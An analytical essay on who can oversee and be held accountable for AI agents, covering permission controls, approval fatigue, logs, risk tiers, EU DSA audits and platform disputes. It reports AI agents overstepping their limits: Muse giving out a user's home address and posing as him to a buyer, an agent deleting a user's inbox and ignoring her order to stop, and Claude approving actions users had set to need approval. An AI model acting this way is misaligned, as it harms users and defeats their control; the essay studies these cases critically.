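A platform can see and stop most of what an agent does if it runs the agent on its own servers. It can do much less if it only lists the agent in a store, and very little if the agent runs on someone's home computer. Even a company with a complete record of what an agent did often can't tell whether an act was wrong, because that depends on what the user authorised.

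Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse made a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about it.

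A content moderator who read those messages would have had no reason to remove them, because sellers often give buyers their addresses. The messages were a problem only because Robb hadn't agreed to the sale or the visit, which the moderator couldn't have known from reading them.

A platform may also need to know an agent's earlier steps to judge a later one. Suppose an agent reads its user's bank statement to work out a holiday budget, then tells a travel agency that the user can spend £4,000. The enquiry looks normal on its own, but it reveals private information and weakens the user's bargaining position. The platform also can't see some effects of an agent's actions because they happen inside other companies. If an agent cancels a hotel booking by mistake, the platform's record may show one successful request, while only the hotel knows whether the room is still free.

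### Knowledge and control

The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if they have knowledge and, at the same time, the ability to control what happens. Reed and colleagues use this argument to explain why AI is hard to regulate. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, the user knows the task but not the weaknesses, and the businesses in between know a little of each.

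The argument works better as a way to divide responsibility among companies than as a requirement of complete knowledge, under which nobody could ever be responsible for an agent or an employee. That division should also take into account what a company could easily have found out, since otherwise a platform could escape responsibility by not looking.

### An agent on the provider's servers

Muse is a good test because Meta runs nearly everything involved. According to Meta (2026), each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud, and a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse is also supposed to get the user's permission before buying anything or emailing anyone. In Robb's case, Meta also owned the marketplace where the conversation took place.

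If the Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it approved the message containing Robb's address, so Meta could have stopped it. It is less clear what Meta knew about Robb's wishes. According to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, Robb had entered his address as the pickup point but never authorised Muse to share it with buyers. A Meta executive replied that in similar complaints, Muse had followed users' direct instructions. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

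Meta could have settled the question by asking Robb before sending the address, and he could have answered in a few seconds. When a provider can find out what the user wants that easily, its ignorance is a poor defence. So the provider passes the test for most of what its agent sends, buys or deletes. It can't undo the effects elsewhere, though, because the buyer would still know the address even if Muse stopped talking to him.

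The provider's responsibility is even clearer when users can't set limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. It found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without approval even though ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for comparable actions.

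### A third-party agent in a store

If the store's owner also runs the agents, as OpenAI does with custom GPTs, this case is close to the previous one. A store that only lists agents can act on submissions and complaints, but it can't see or stop a particular purchase.

The company whose assistant uses the add-on can fill part of this gap, but its controls are often crude. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that MCP leaves authorisation to the application running the agent. Some applications have detailed controls for their own features but offer only choices such as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for the same functions in outside tools. A user who picks "Always Allow" for a calendar tool may have approved both reading appointments and deleting them.

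A store meets the knowledge-and-control test for what it can inspect, such as a skill that requests access to email for no good reason. It also meets the test if it keeps a listing up after receiving credible reports of harm. It does not meet the test when an agent makes a purchase that breaks a limit the store never saw. A store could learn more by requiring authors to report what their agents do, but this would give it a lot of private information about people who only wanted to install an add-on.

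### An agent on the user's own computer

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her rule was sensible, but nothing outside the agent enforced it.

Such an agent may have no provider that can suspend it. If it uses a commercial model over the internet, the model's developer receives much of the text and can close the account. But the developer doesn't run the agent's commands, and the user can switch to a model that runs entirely on their own hardware. The store that supplied a skill usually sees nothing after the download.

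In principle the user can see and control what the agent does, since she owns the computer and can switch it off, but she may be asleep or unable to understand what the agent is doing. Security software can help. Avast sells a tool for OpenClaw and other agents that checks each command before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. Such a tool can detect a dangerous download more easily than an unwanted deletion, because many people want an agent to delete email.

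The email company is better placed to limit the damage. It could require extra confirmation for mass deletions, or keep deleted messages for 30 days. It doesn't need to know why the agent is deleting the messages, or even that an agent is involved.

### A task passed between companies

Suppose a user asks her assistant for a refundable hotel room under £200. The assistant passes the job to a travel company's agent, which asks a hotel chain's agent for "a room under £200". The hotel chain's agent books a non-refundable room for £180. The travel company and the hotel each have a log of a successful booking, even though the requirement for a refundable room was lost before the request reached the hotel chain's agent.

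Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a harder version of the problem. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Under American copyright law, the user may escape liability for the copying because she had no "right and ability to supervise" those agents. The agents can't be defendants, and the developer can argue that it made a general tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability chasm".

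No company in the hotel example fully passes the test. The first provider knew what the user wanted, but the hotel controlled the booking without knowing this. The best solution is probably to make the first provider accountable to the user, because it accepted her instruction and chose to pass it on. It could then require its partners to receive her conditions in full and confirm them before booking.

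Exchanges between agents are still unusual for consumers. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied at the end of 2025 supported Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for such exchanges, and all six were business platforms. There is therefore still some time to agree on rules before the first large disputes.

### Who has to operate each control?

Platforms have several ways to limit agents, but most require someone else's cooperation. The table's counts out of 30 come from Staufer and colleagues and include 13 business platforms. The findings on permission scopes come from Michael and Roesner.

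| Control | Who has to operate it? | Use in deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scopes, which limit the data and services an agent can use | The user chooses them; the provider and the connected service enforce them | Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder |
| Spending limits | The user sets them; the provider or card issuer enforces them | Muse can pay with single-use cards, but these don't cap spending unless they carry a limit |
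| Confirmation before irreversible acts | The provider asks and the user answers | Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments |
| Activity logs | Whoever runs the agent | 10 of 30 show detailed records of actions; 12 have no usage monitoring or only warn about usage limits |
| Agent identifiers | The provider attaches them and other companies check them | 7 of 30 publish stable identifiers; 6 resemble ordinary Chrome traffic |
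| Suspension | The user or provider stops the agent; other companies can cut off access | 20 of 30 document a way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously don't |

The single-use cards come from the payment company Stripe and hide the user's real card details from websites, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. They protect well against a shop that leaks card numbers, but an agent that spends too much is a different problem.

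Identifiers also have limits. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. The signature shows which company's agent made the request, but not who sent the agent or what that person allowed it to do. People also need to know when they are dealing with an agent. Robb's buyer thought he was talking to Robb throughout, and 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI.

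Suspending an agent can leave its earlier requests unresolved. Suppose an agent sends a £90 payment and gets no reply, and the user withdraws its access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this prevents a second attempt but doesn't settle what happened to the first. The user may believe she stopped a payment that has already gone through. A good off switch would therefore also cancel pending requests where possible and tell the user which ones succeeded.

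Some controls appear stronger than they are. When Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for a tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Claude sometimes approved actions itself, including the creation of an email draft. Creating a draft is fairly harmless, but users could stop these automatic approvals only by blocking the tool. Users who expect to be asked for approval also have less reason to watch what the agent does.

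### People approve things they didn't ask for

Yan tested how well people use these controls. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
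|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed routine actions and asked about the rest | 54% | 10.0 |
| The user set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 40% | 10.9 |

The middle row is the most worrying for platforms because participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions even though the model asked them about all seven. The rules did worse mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

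The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and Yan added some people to the rules group without random assignment. The difference between the rules and the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, but they would also see far more than 18 prompts over a year. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, according to Techlicious. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, although Anthropic itself blames the high approval rate for "approval fatigue".

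A provider shouldn't escape responsibility just because the user clicked "yes" to a fifteenth question that morning. It should ask fewer and better questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. Robb could have approved one decision, such as "sell the keyboard for at least $40, and give out my address only after I accept the buyer". Muse could then have sent a dozen messages about the keyboard without interrupting him.

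Some actions also need to be reversible. In Yan's experiment, 35% of the people who had to approve each action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that they hadn't asked it to touch. If the agent had moved the file to a recycling bin instead, all of them could have recovered it, including those who weren't paying attention.

### The privacy cost of logs

A detailed activity log is useful in a dispute, but it can contain a person's medical appointments, arguments with relatives and bank balance. Some of this information belongs to people who never agreed to use an agent, such as those who wrote to the user.

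Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't undo its exposure to the data. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read all the card's past transactions within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets users turn off memory sharing between ChatGPT and its "dots" agents, but doing so doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received. Researchers have paid little attention to providers as a privacy risk. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one addressed users who want to keep data from the provider.

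One reply is that a log doesn't need to contain everything. In Robb's case, it would have been enough to record when Muse sent a home address to a stranger, which permission it relied on, and that it didn't ask first. The provider could leave out the rest of the conversation and delete the entry after the period for complaints had passed. Such a short log works less well when the dispute is about what an instruction meant, because someone will eventually need to read the user's exact words, such as "nothing too expensive".

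Another reply is to keep the full log where only the user can open it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Meta said it would introduce a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts the agent's entire cloud computer, including conversations, and gives the user the decryption key. If this works as described, the Sentinel could presumably still block a message from inside that computer, but no Meta employee could read it. The user could open the log if she wanted a refund.

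This would protect privacy well, but although Meta's software could stop individual acts, Meta might not notice that one skill was steering thousands of people to the same expensive shop. A sensible compromise would be for each agent to send back only counts, such as how many purchases went over a limit and which skill was active. The provider could then ask a few affected users for permission to look at their logs. Even counts can identify people if the skill is rare, so the provider should combine them across many users before anyone sees them.

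### Is there such a thing as a low-risk agent?

It is hard to say whether an assistant is low-risk when it can both draft a birthday message and move someone's savings, but moving the savings is fairly clearly the riskier act.

Item 11 of China's Opinions sorts agents by field, and item 6 sorts decisions into user-only, user-authorised and autonomous ones. In Geopolitechs' translation, item 6 doesn't specify which decisions belong in which group, and nothing connects the groups to the tiers in item 11. The table shows one possible sorting.

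| What the agent does | By product or sector | By permission |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a message to a buyer | Low-risk | Autonomous |
| Sends a stranger the user's address | Low-risk | Needs authorisation |
| Buys groceries within a weekly budget | Probably low-risk | Authorised in advance |
| Moves £5,000 of savings to a new account | Low-risk in a general assistant, sensitive in a banking app | User only |
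| Ranks job applicants | High-risk in the EU | Autonomous, because it only reads files and writes a list |

Permission tiers work much better for protecting savings, because a transfer is equally dangerous whichever app makes it. Companies already do something similar within a single product. According to AARP, ChatGPT's agent asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

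But the last row shows why permission tiers can't replace sector rules. An agent that ranks job applicants doesn't spend, send or delete anything, but it can still keep someone from getting a job. Permission tiers mostly cover an agent's external actions, whereas Nannini and colleagues also consider the field it is used in and the people whose rights it affects.

A different proposal, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and moves liability from the user towards developers as the levels rise. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driver's seat when the car is driving itself. This fits the knowledge-and-control argument well and is a reasonable way to decide who should pay. It is a poorer guide to risk, because an agent that moves £5,000 at a single command has hardly any autonomy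 but can do far more damage than one that spends an hour researching holidays alone.

Permission tiers have practical problems too. Two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as reading private messages and posting in public. Tools can also end up in the wrong category. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their likely consequences, then simulated a user banning one category at a time. The classifier missed 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so the classifier might do better in ordinary use, but a 14% miss rate is too high if the banned category is spending money.

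The most workable approach uses both systems. The sector would set the minimum duties, and an agent in an everyday field would keep its exemption only while its powers stayed within a published list. A provider that added bank transfers in a software update would have to meet stricter duties for that feature, but not for drafting birthday messages. Nannini and colleagues already recommend that providers keep a full inventory of an agent's external actions, and that inventory could serve as the list.

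Browser agents are harder for a provider to control, because the same ability to click on a web page lets them read the news or empty a bank account. A provider can try to recognise a transfer page, but it will sometimes miss one. The bank can be much more certain because it knows when someone is adding a new payee, and it can require approval on the customer's own phone even if it doesn't know that an agent is involved.

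## Can outsiders tell whether a platform is doing the job?

Outsiders can usually tell whether a large platform has rules, a complaints system and a compliance department, but rarely how often it makes mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most elaborate checks so far, including a public database of moderation decisions, yearly risk assessments, outside audits and access for researchers. These checks have exposed some poor practice, but all of them depend partly on what the platform chooses to record, and none regularly gives the public an independently measured error rate.

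### The database of moderation decisions

When an online platform in the EU removes or restricts something a user posted, it must generally send that user a "statement of reasons". Unless the company is small, it must also send a copy to the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023, and anyone can search or download it. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that companies had previously published totals covering six months or more, so outsiders could hardly study individual decisions.

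The form has 35 fields. The platform states what it restricted, whether it relied on the law or on its own terms, and whether it used automation. It also picks one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026).

Suppose an agent store delists the warranty skill. The store's database entry might show that it removed a listing under its own terms, the date it did so, and that the check was automated. The entry wouldn't contain the skill's instructions, so a reader couldn't judge whether the store was right. For social networks, this omission is hard to avoid because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, the database must exclude personal data. A skill usually contains very little personal data, so an agent store could publish the line that broke its rules.

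Early research found large gaps in the data. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million entries from the eight largest social networks, made in the database's first 100 days, with the companies' own transparency reports. Many entries were inconsistent, and X had the most problems. X recorded no automated decisions, although its own report described some automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a similar mismatch for Facebook and Instagram. Some of these mismatches may come from differing definitions. For example, if software deleted a copy of a post that a person had already judged, a company might call the removal "automated" in one place and "partly automated" in another.

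The reasons platforms give are often uninformative. The law requires them to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites earlier research that found most entries mention only a breach of the platform's terms.

The Commission has standardised the format of transparency reports since July 2025, which should make companies easier to compare. Some problems remain, and on 2 December 2026 the Commission met the largest platforms to discuss category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

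### Why counts of removals don't measure accuracy

Even a complete and consistent database wouldn't show how accurate a platform's decisions are. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that TikTok made over 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. This could mean that TikTok had more rule-breaking posts, stricter rules or better detection, or that it deleted far more harmless material.

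A platform adds an entry to the database only when it acts, so harmful posts that stay up don't appear there. Wrongful removals do appear, but they look the same as correct ones. Similarly, an agent store that reports delisting 500 skills could have caught nearly every harmful skill or missed thousands.

Transparency reports must include error rates for automated moderation, but platforms measure these rates themselves and may count only the decisions they reversed on appeal.

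### Risk assessments and audits

The largest platforms and search engines must assess their "systemic" risks every year and pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the DSA. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion. The platform then publishes the results, usually in late November, with confidential parts removed.

Some of the 2026 documents were still missing on 1 December, so nobody has a full count for this round. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines. Some of the figures in the reports have the same weakness as the database. For instance, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos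 this was.

At least one auditor in this round was openly critical. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

The latest complete count covers 2025. It comes from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), and KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it isn't a neutral observer. Of 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion, two received no overall opinion, and only two avoided both. The opinions on individual obligations look much better:

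| Opinion on individual obligations | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible because a platform can meet nearly all its obligations and still receive a negative overall opinion, so the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing companies. The opinions on individual obligations are more informative. For example, 43% of the 2025 reports contained a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to a report they submitted and how they can challenge the decision.

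Auditors also sometimes decline to reach a conclusion. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that first-round auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main risk duties, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. Outsiders therefore had no audit opinion in the cases where they most needed one. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in such cases because, it said, the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert thinks the auditors also feared being contradicted later and held liable.

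A positive audit opinion can also mean very little. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, and rarely whether its conclusions were right. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms' audits on the disclosure of influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the disclosure duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigor.

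The pornography site Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit result in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Stripchat had broken the DSA, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (K, 2026). The Commission criticised the site's risk assessment and its reliance on visitors to declare their own age. Stripchat may yet win the dispute, but the auditor and the regulator evidently had very different ideas of what compliance required.

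The Commission's own reviews have been more demanding. It called Meta's assessment of the risk from under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta hadn't properly considered outside evidence on how many children used them. It fined Temu for a poor risk assessment. These cases show that a risk assessment can be useful when someone with legal powers compares it with independent evidence, but the Commission couldn't do that much work every year for every platform.

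### Do auditors depend on the platforms that pay them?

Before the DSA became law, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Taming the Few* (2021) that its audits were at risk of capture by the companies being audited. Those companies are very few and very large, so an auditor that loses one as a client can't easily replace it and has a reason to avoid offending any of them.

X is the best example so far. Its first auditor, FTI, was the only one in the 2024 round to give negative opinions on risk management, and it did so despite the Commission's open investigation. X cited that investigation in declining to follow FTI's recommendations, then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. For 2025, KPMG counted no negative opinions on X's individual obligations, although the overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

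The DSA partly protects auditors' independence. It bans fees that depend on the result, prevents a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and stops auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before or after an audit. Most platforms also haven't shopped around for auditors. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports by late 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, and Pornhub evidently kept FTI after a bad result. Auditors also had no settled benchmark for a good risk assessment, so a cautious firm might write a vague opinion even if the Commission, rather than the platform, paid it.

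So the X case is strong evidence that a platform can get rid of a critical auditor, but weaker evidence that fees explain most of the lenient opinions. Fixing the incentive still makes sense because it is fairly easy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed how factories got their pollution audits. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors falsely reported factories as compliant about 80% less often, and the factories then cut their pollution.

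The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a risk assessment. But agent platforms could use the same arrangement, with the platform paying a levy and the regulator choosing the auditor. It would also suit the private certifiers in Senator Warner's bill.

### X and access for researchers

Researchers can check a platform without being paid by it, but they need data. The DSA lets eligible researchers collect information that is public on the platform, and lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request other data to study systemic risks.

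On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) gives the reported split as about €45 million for misleading "verified" badges, €35 million for a poor advertising repository and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The repository lacked required details about the ads. X's terms forbade researchers to collect public data automatically, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes its procedure for granting access as "fraught with obstacles".

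X and related parties have challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In one case, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission interpreted the duties on ad repositories and researcher access too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026).

In the meantime, under a plan the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, X has agreed to improve the repository's search features, publish more about each ad, process researchers' applications faster and give them free access to public data. It will also stop banning eligible researchers from collecting that data themselves. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an outside audit will follow. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the national regulators' joint board considered the whole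 plan insufficient because it found the audit measures insufficient. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway.

Regulators can be secretive as well. X sent the Commission its first risk assessment in September 2023, and the Commission refused access to the full report without examining which parts needed to stay confidential. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman confirmed a finding of maladministration over that refusal, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. A platform's commercial secrets deserve some protection, but a risk assessment published in full only several years later is of little use to people choosing a service now.

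ChatGPT will be an early test of whether researchers can get data from a company that runs agents. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to offer researchers both access to public data and the vetted route. Public data won't reveal much about an agent, because it makes purchases and sends emails in private sessions. Researchers would need the vetted route, and OpenAI might argue that purchases fall outside it. If a platform refuses access, researchers may have to wait for a regulator to act. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), EU case law hasn't yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against a platform themselves.

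### How Meta cleaned up its ad library

A public archive can mislead even if every entry in it is correct. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on its platforms, and regulators use it to look for scams. Reuters reported at the end of 2025, again from internal documents, that Meta's staff had identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for to find scam ads. Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Meta feared at the time that Japan would make it verify all advertisers, and it later used the method in other countries.

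Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was misleading. He said ads deleted from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer scam ads overall.

Stone is right that the deletions did some good, since nobody could fall for those ads afterwards. But they made the library a much worse measure of the scam ads that remained. Suppose a platform has 10,000 scam ads and a regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If the platform deletes only those 500, the regulator sees a 100% drop, while the real drop is 5%.

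An agent store that knows which skills researchers usually test, or which words they search for, could clean up that part of its catalogue and leave the rest alone. To prevent this, outsiders should draw their own random sample from the full catalogue at a time the store can't predict.

### What would an agent platform have to publish?

Outsiders can know a platform's error rates only if the platform publishes how many agents and actions it checked and lets someone else review samples of its decisions. Incidents, suspensions and appeals help explain the errors but can't replace the samples.

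| What to publish | What outsiders could learn from it | What it would still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, skills and actions checked, and the total of each | How much of the activity any check covers | Whether the checks work |
| Random samples of passed and flagged cases, reviewed by outsiders | The rates of missed harm and false alarms | Very rare harms, and those that look normal in a single session |
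| Incidents, with the loss and the date the platform first knew | How serious the harm is and how quickly the platform reacts | Harm that nobody noticed |
| Suspensions and delistings, with the rule and the evidence | Whether the platform applies its rules consistently | Agents it should have suspended |
| Appeals, their outcomes and how long they took | Whether the platform corrects mistakes in time to help | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

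Outsiders need totals to interpret a platform's figures. Blocking 3,000 payments means something quite different for a service with 10,000 payments than for one with 50 million. The platform should also define in advance what counts as an action, because treating every click as an action would make its error rate look tiny.

A store that only lists skills can't provide samples of sessions, because it doesn't see the sessions. It could still let outsiders test a random sample of its skills, and it could publish how many skills it had checked before listing them.

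### A random sample of 1,000 sessions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant provider runs two million agent sessions in a month. Its monitoring system flags and stops 20,000 and lets the other 1.98 million through. An outside reviewer draws 1,000 sessions at random from those that went through and compares what each agent did with what the user had authorised. In 12, the agent did something harmful that the provider missed, such as spending over a limit.

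The estimated rate of missed harm is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. For a sample of n sessions and an estimated rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. This formula is slightly off when the harm is rare, and the more accurate Wilson interval gives a range of 0.7% to 2.1%. The provider therefore missed about 24,000 harmful sessions that month, and the true number is probably between 14,000 and 41,000.

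That is a wide range, but it is far more informative than knowing that the provider stopped 20,000 sessions. To halve the margin of error, the reviewer would need about four times as many sessions. If the reviewer found no harm in the 1,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or nearly 6,000 sessions a month.

A second sample would show how many of the stopped sessions were harmless. Say the reviewer examines 400 of the 20,000 and finds that 140, or 35%, were harmful. That would mean the provider stopped about 7,000 harmful sessions and interrupted about 13,000 harmless ones. The two samples together indicate that it caught roughly 7,000 of 31,000 harmful sessions, or 23%. Because the number it missed is uncertain, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 34%.

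The reviewer's mistakes matter a lot when harm is this rare. If the reviewer marks just 1% of the harmless sessions as harmful, that adds about ten false cases to the 12 real ones and nearly doubles the estimate. A second person should check every session the first one marks as harmful, and ask the user if the instructions were unclear. They should also check some of the sessions marked harmless, in case the first reviewer missed any harm.

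The outside reviewer also has to choose which sessions to examine. The provider could first hand over a complete list of session numbers, without the sessions' contents, and the reviewer could then pick 1,000. To check that the list is complete, the reviewer could compare it with the payment company's purchase records.

Privacy is a harder problem. Asking users for permission to read their sessions would protect them, but it could bias the sample, since people who lost money may be more willing to share a session than people with something embarrassing in it. A law could instead let reviewers read sessions on the provider's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the totals. If a service encrypts everything so that only the user can read it, reviewers would have to rely on volunteers.

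Reviewing a sample of 1,000 sessions at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or a little over six weeks for one person. A large provider could easily pay for that every month. Mystery shopping would still be needed to find skills that steer purchases. The sample would also probably miss a theft that happens once in a million sessions, which compulsory incident reports are more likely to reveal.

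## Does platform supervision serve the platform?

Platform supervision sometimes serves the platform at the public's expense. The evidence is strongest where safety rules also keep competitors out, because courts and competition authorities have examined several such rules in detail. Companies that supervise their own AI agents have a similar conflict of interest, though there is little direct evidence yet because their products are so new. A regulator can also come to depend on the firm it supervises, as happened in American aviation before two crashes killed 346 people.

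### Safety rules that hurt competitors

Apple introduced Screen Time, its own tool for limiting phone use, in September 2018. The New York Times found the following April that within a year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps. Apple said these apps used a technology meant for companies to manage employees' phones, which gave developers too much access to children's devices. The risk was real, but Apple had tolerated the technology for years, and in June 2019 it let parental-control apps use it again under stricter privacy rules. Apple could have introduced those rules without removing any apps first.

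In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the pop-up iPhone apps must use to ask permission to track people. The authority did not object to protecting privacy, but it found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Other companies' apps often had to ask for consent twice, once through Apple's pop-up and once to comply with privacy law, and this hurt small publishers most.

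Google gave security as one reason for keeping an Italian app off Android Auto, its system for car screens. The app, from the energy group Enel, helped drivers find and book charging points, and some of its functions overlapped with Google Maps. Italy fined Google €102 million in 2021 for excluding it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that security can justify such a refusal if the app would really endanger the platform. Otherwise, the platform may have to build the connection the app needs within a reasonable time, possibly for a fair payment.

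These cases don't show that app-store security is a pretext. In 2021, the American judge in a lawsuit by the games company Epic accepted that security was a valid reason for Apple to keep other app stores off the iPhone, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. A rule can protect users and hurt rivals at once, so trying to find the platform's true motive may not settle much. It is more useful to ask whether the platform applies the rule to its own products and whether a milder rule would have worked.

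### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use Amazon's store. In a letter the following October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and refusing to let the agent identify itself. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

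Amazon at first won an injunction on 9 March 2026, when a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool. On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

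The ruling removes the injunction that had suggested an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's. But it doesn't establish a right to use an agent. The court said it was deciding only what "access" means on the evidence before it, and that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

Amazon's security evidence didn't impress the court. Amazon cited several researchers, but Perplexity said it had since fixed the risks and pointed out that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Amazon also argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and so damage Amazon's reputation. Smith considered this harm rather abstract, partly because customers had chosen to use the assistant.

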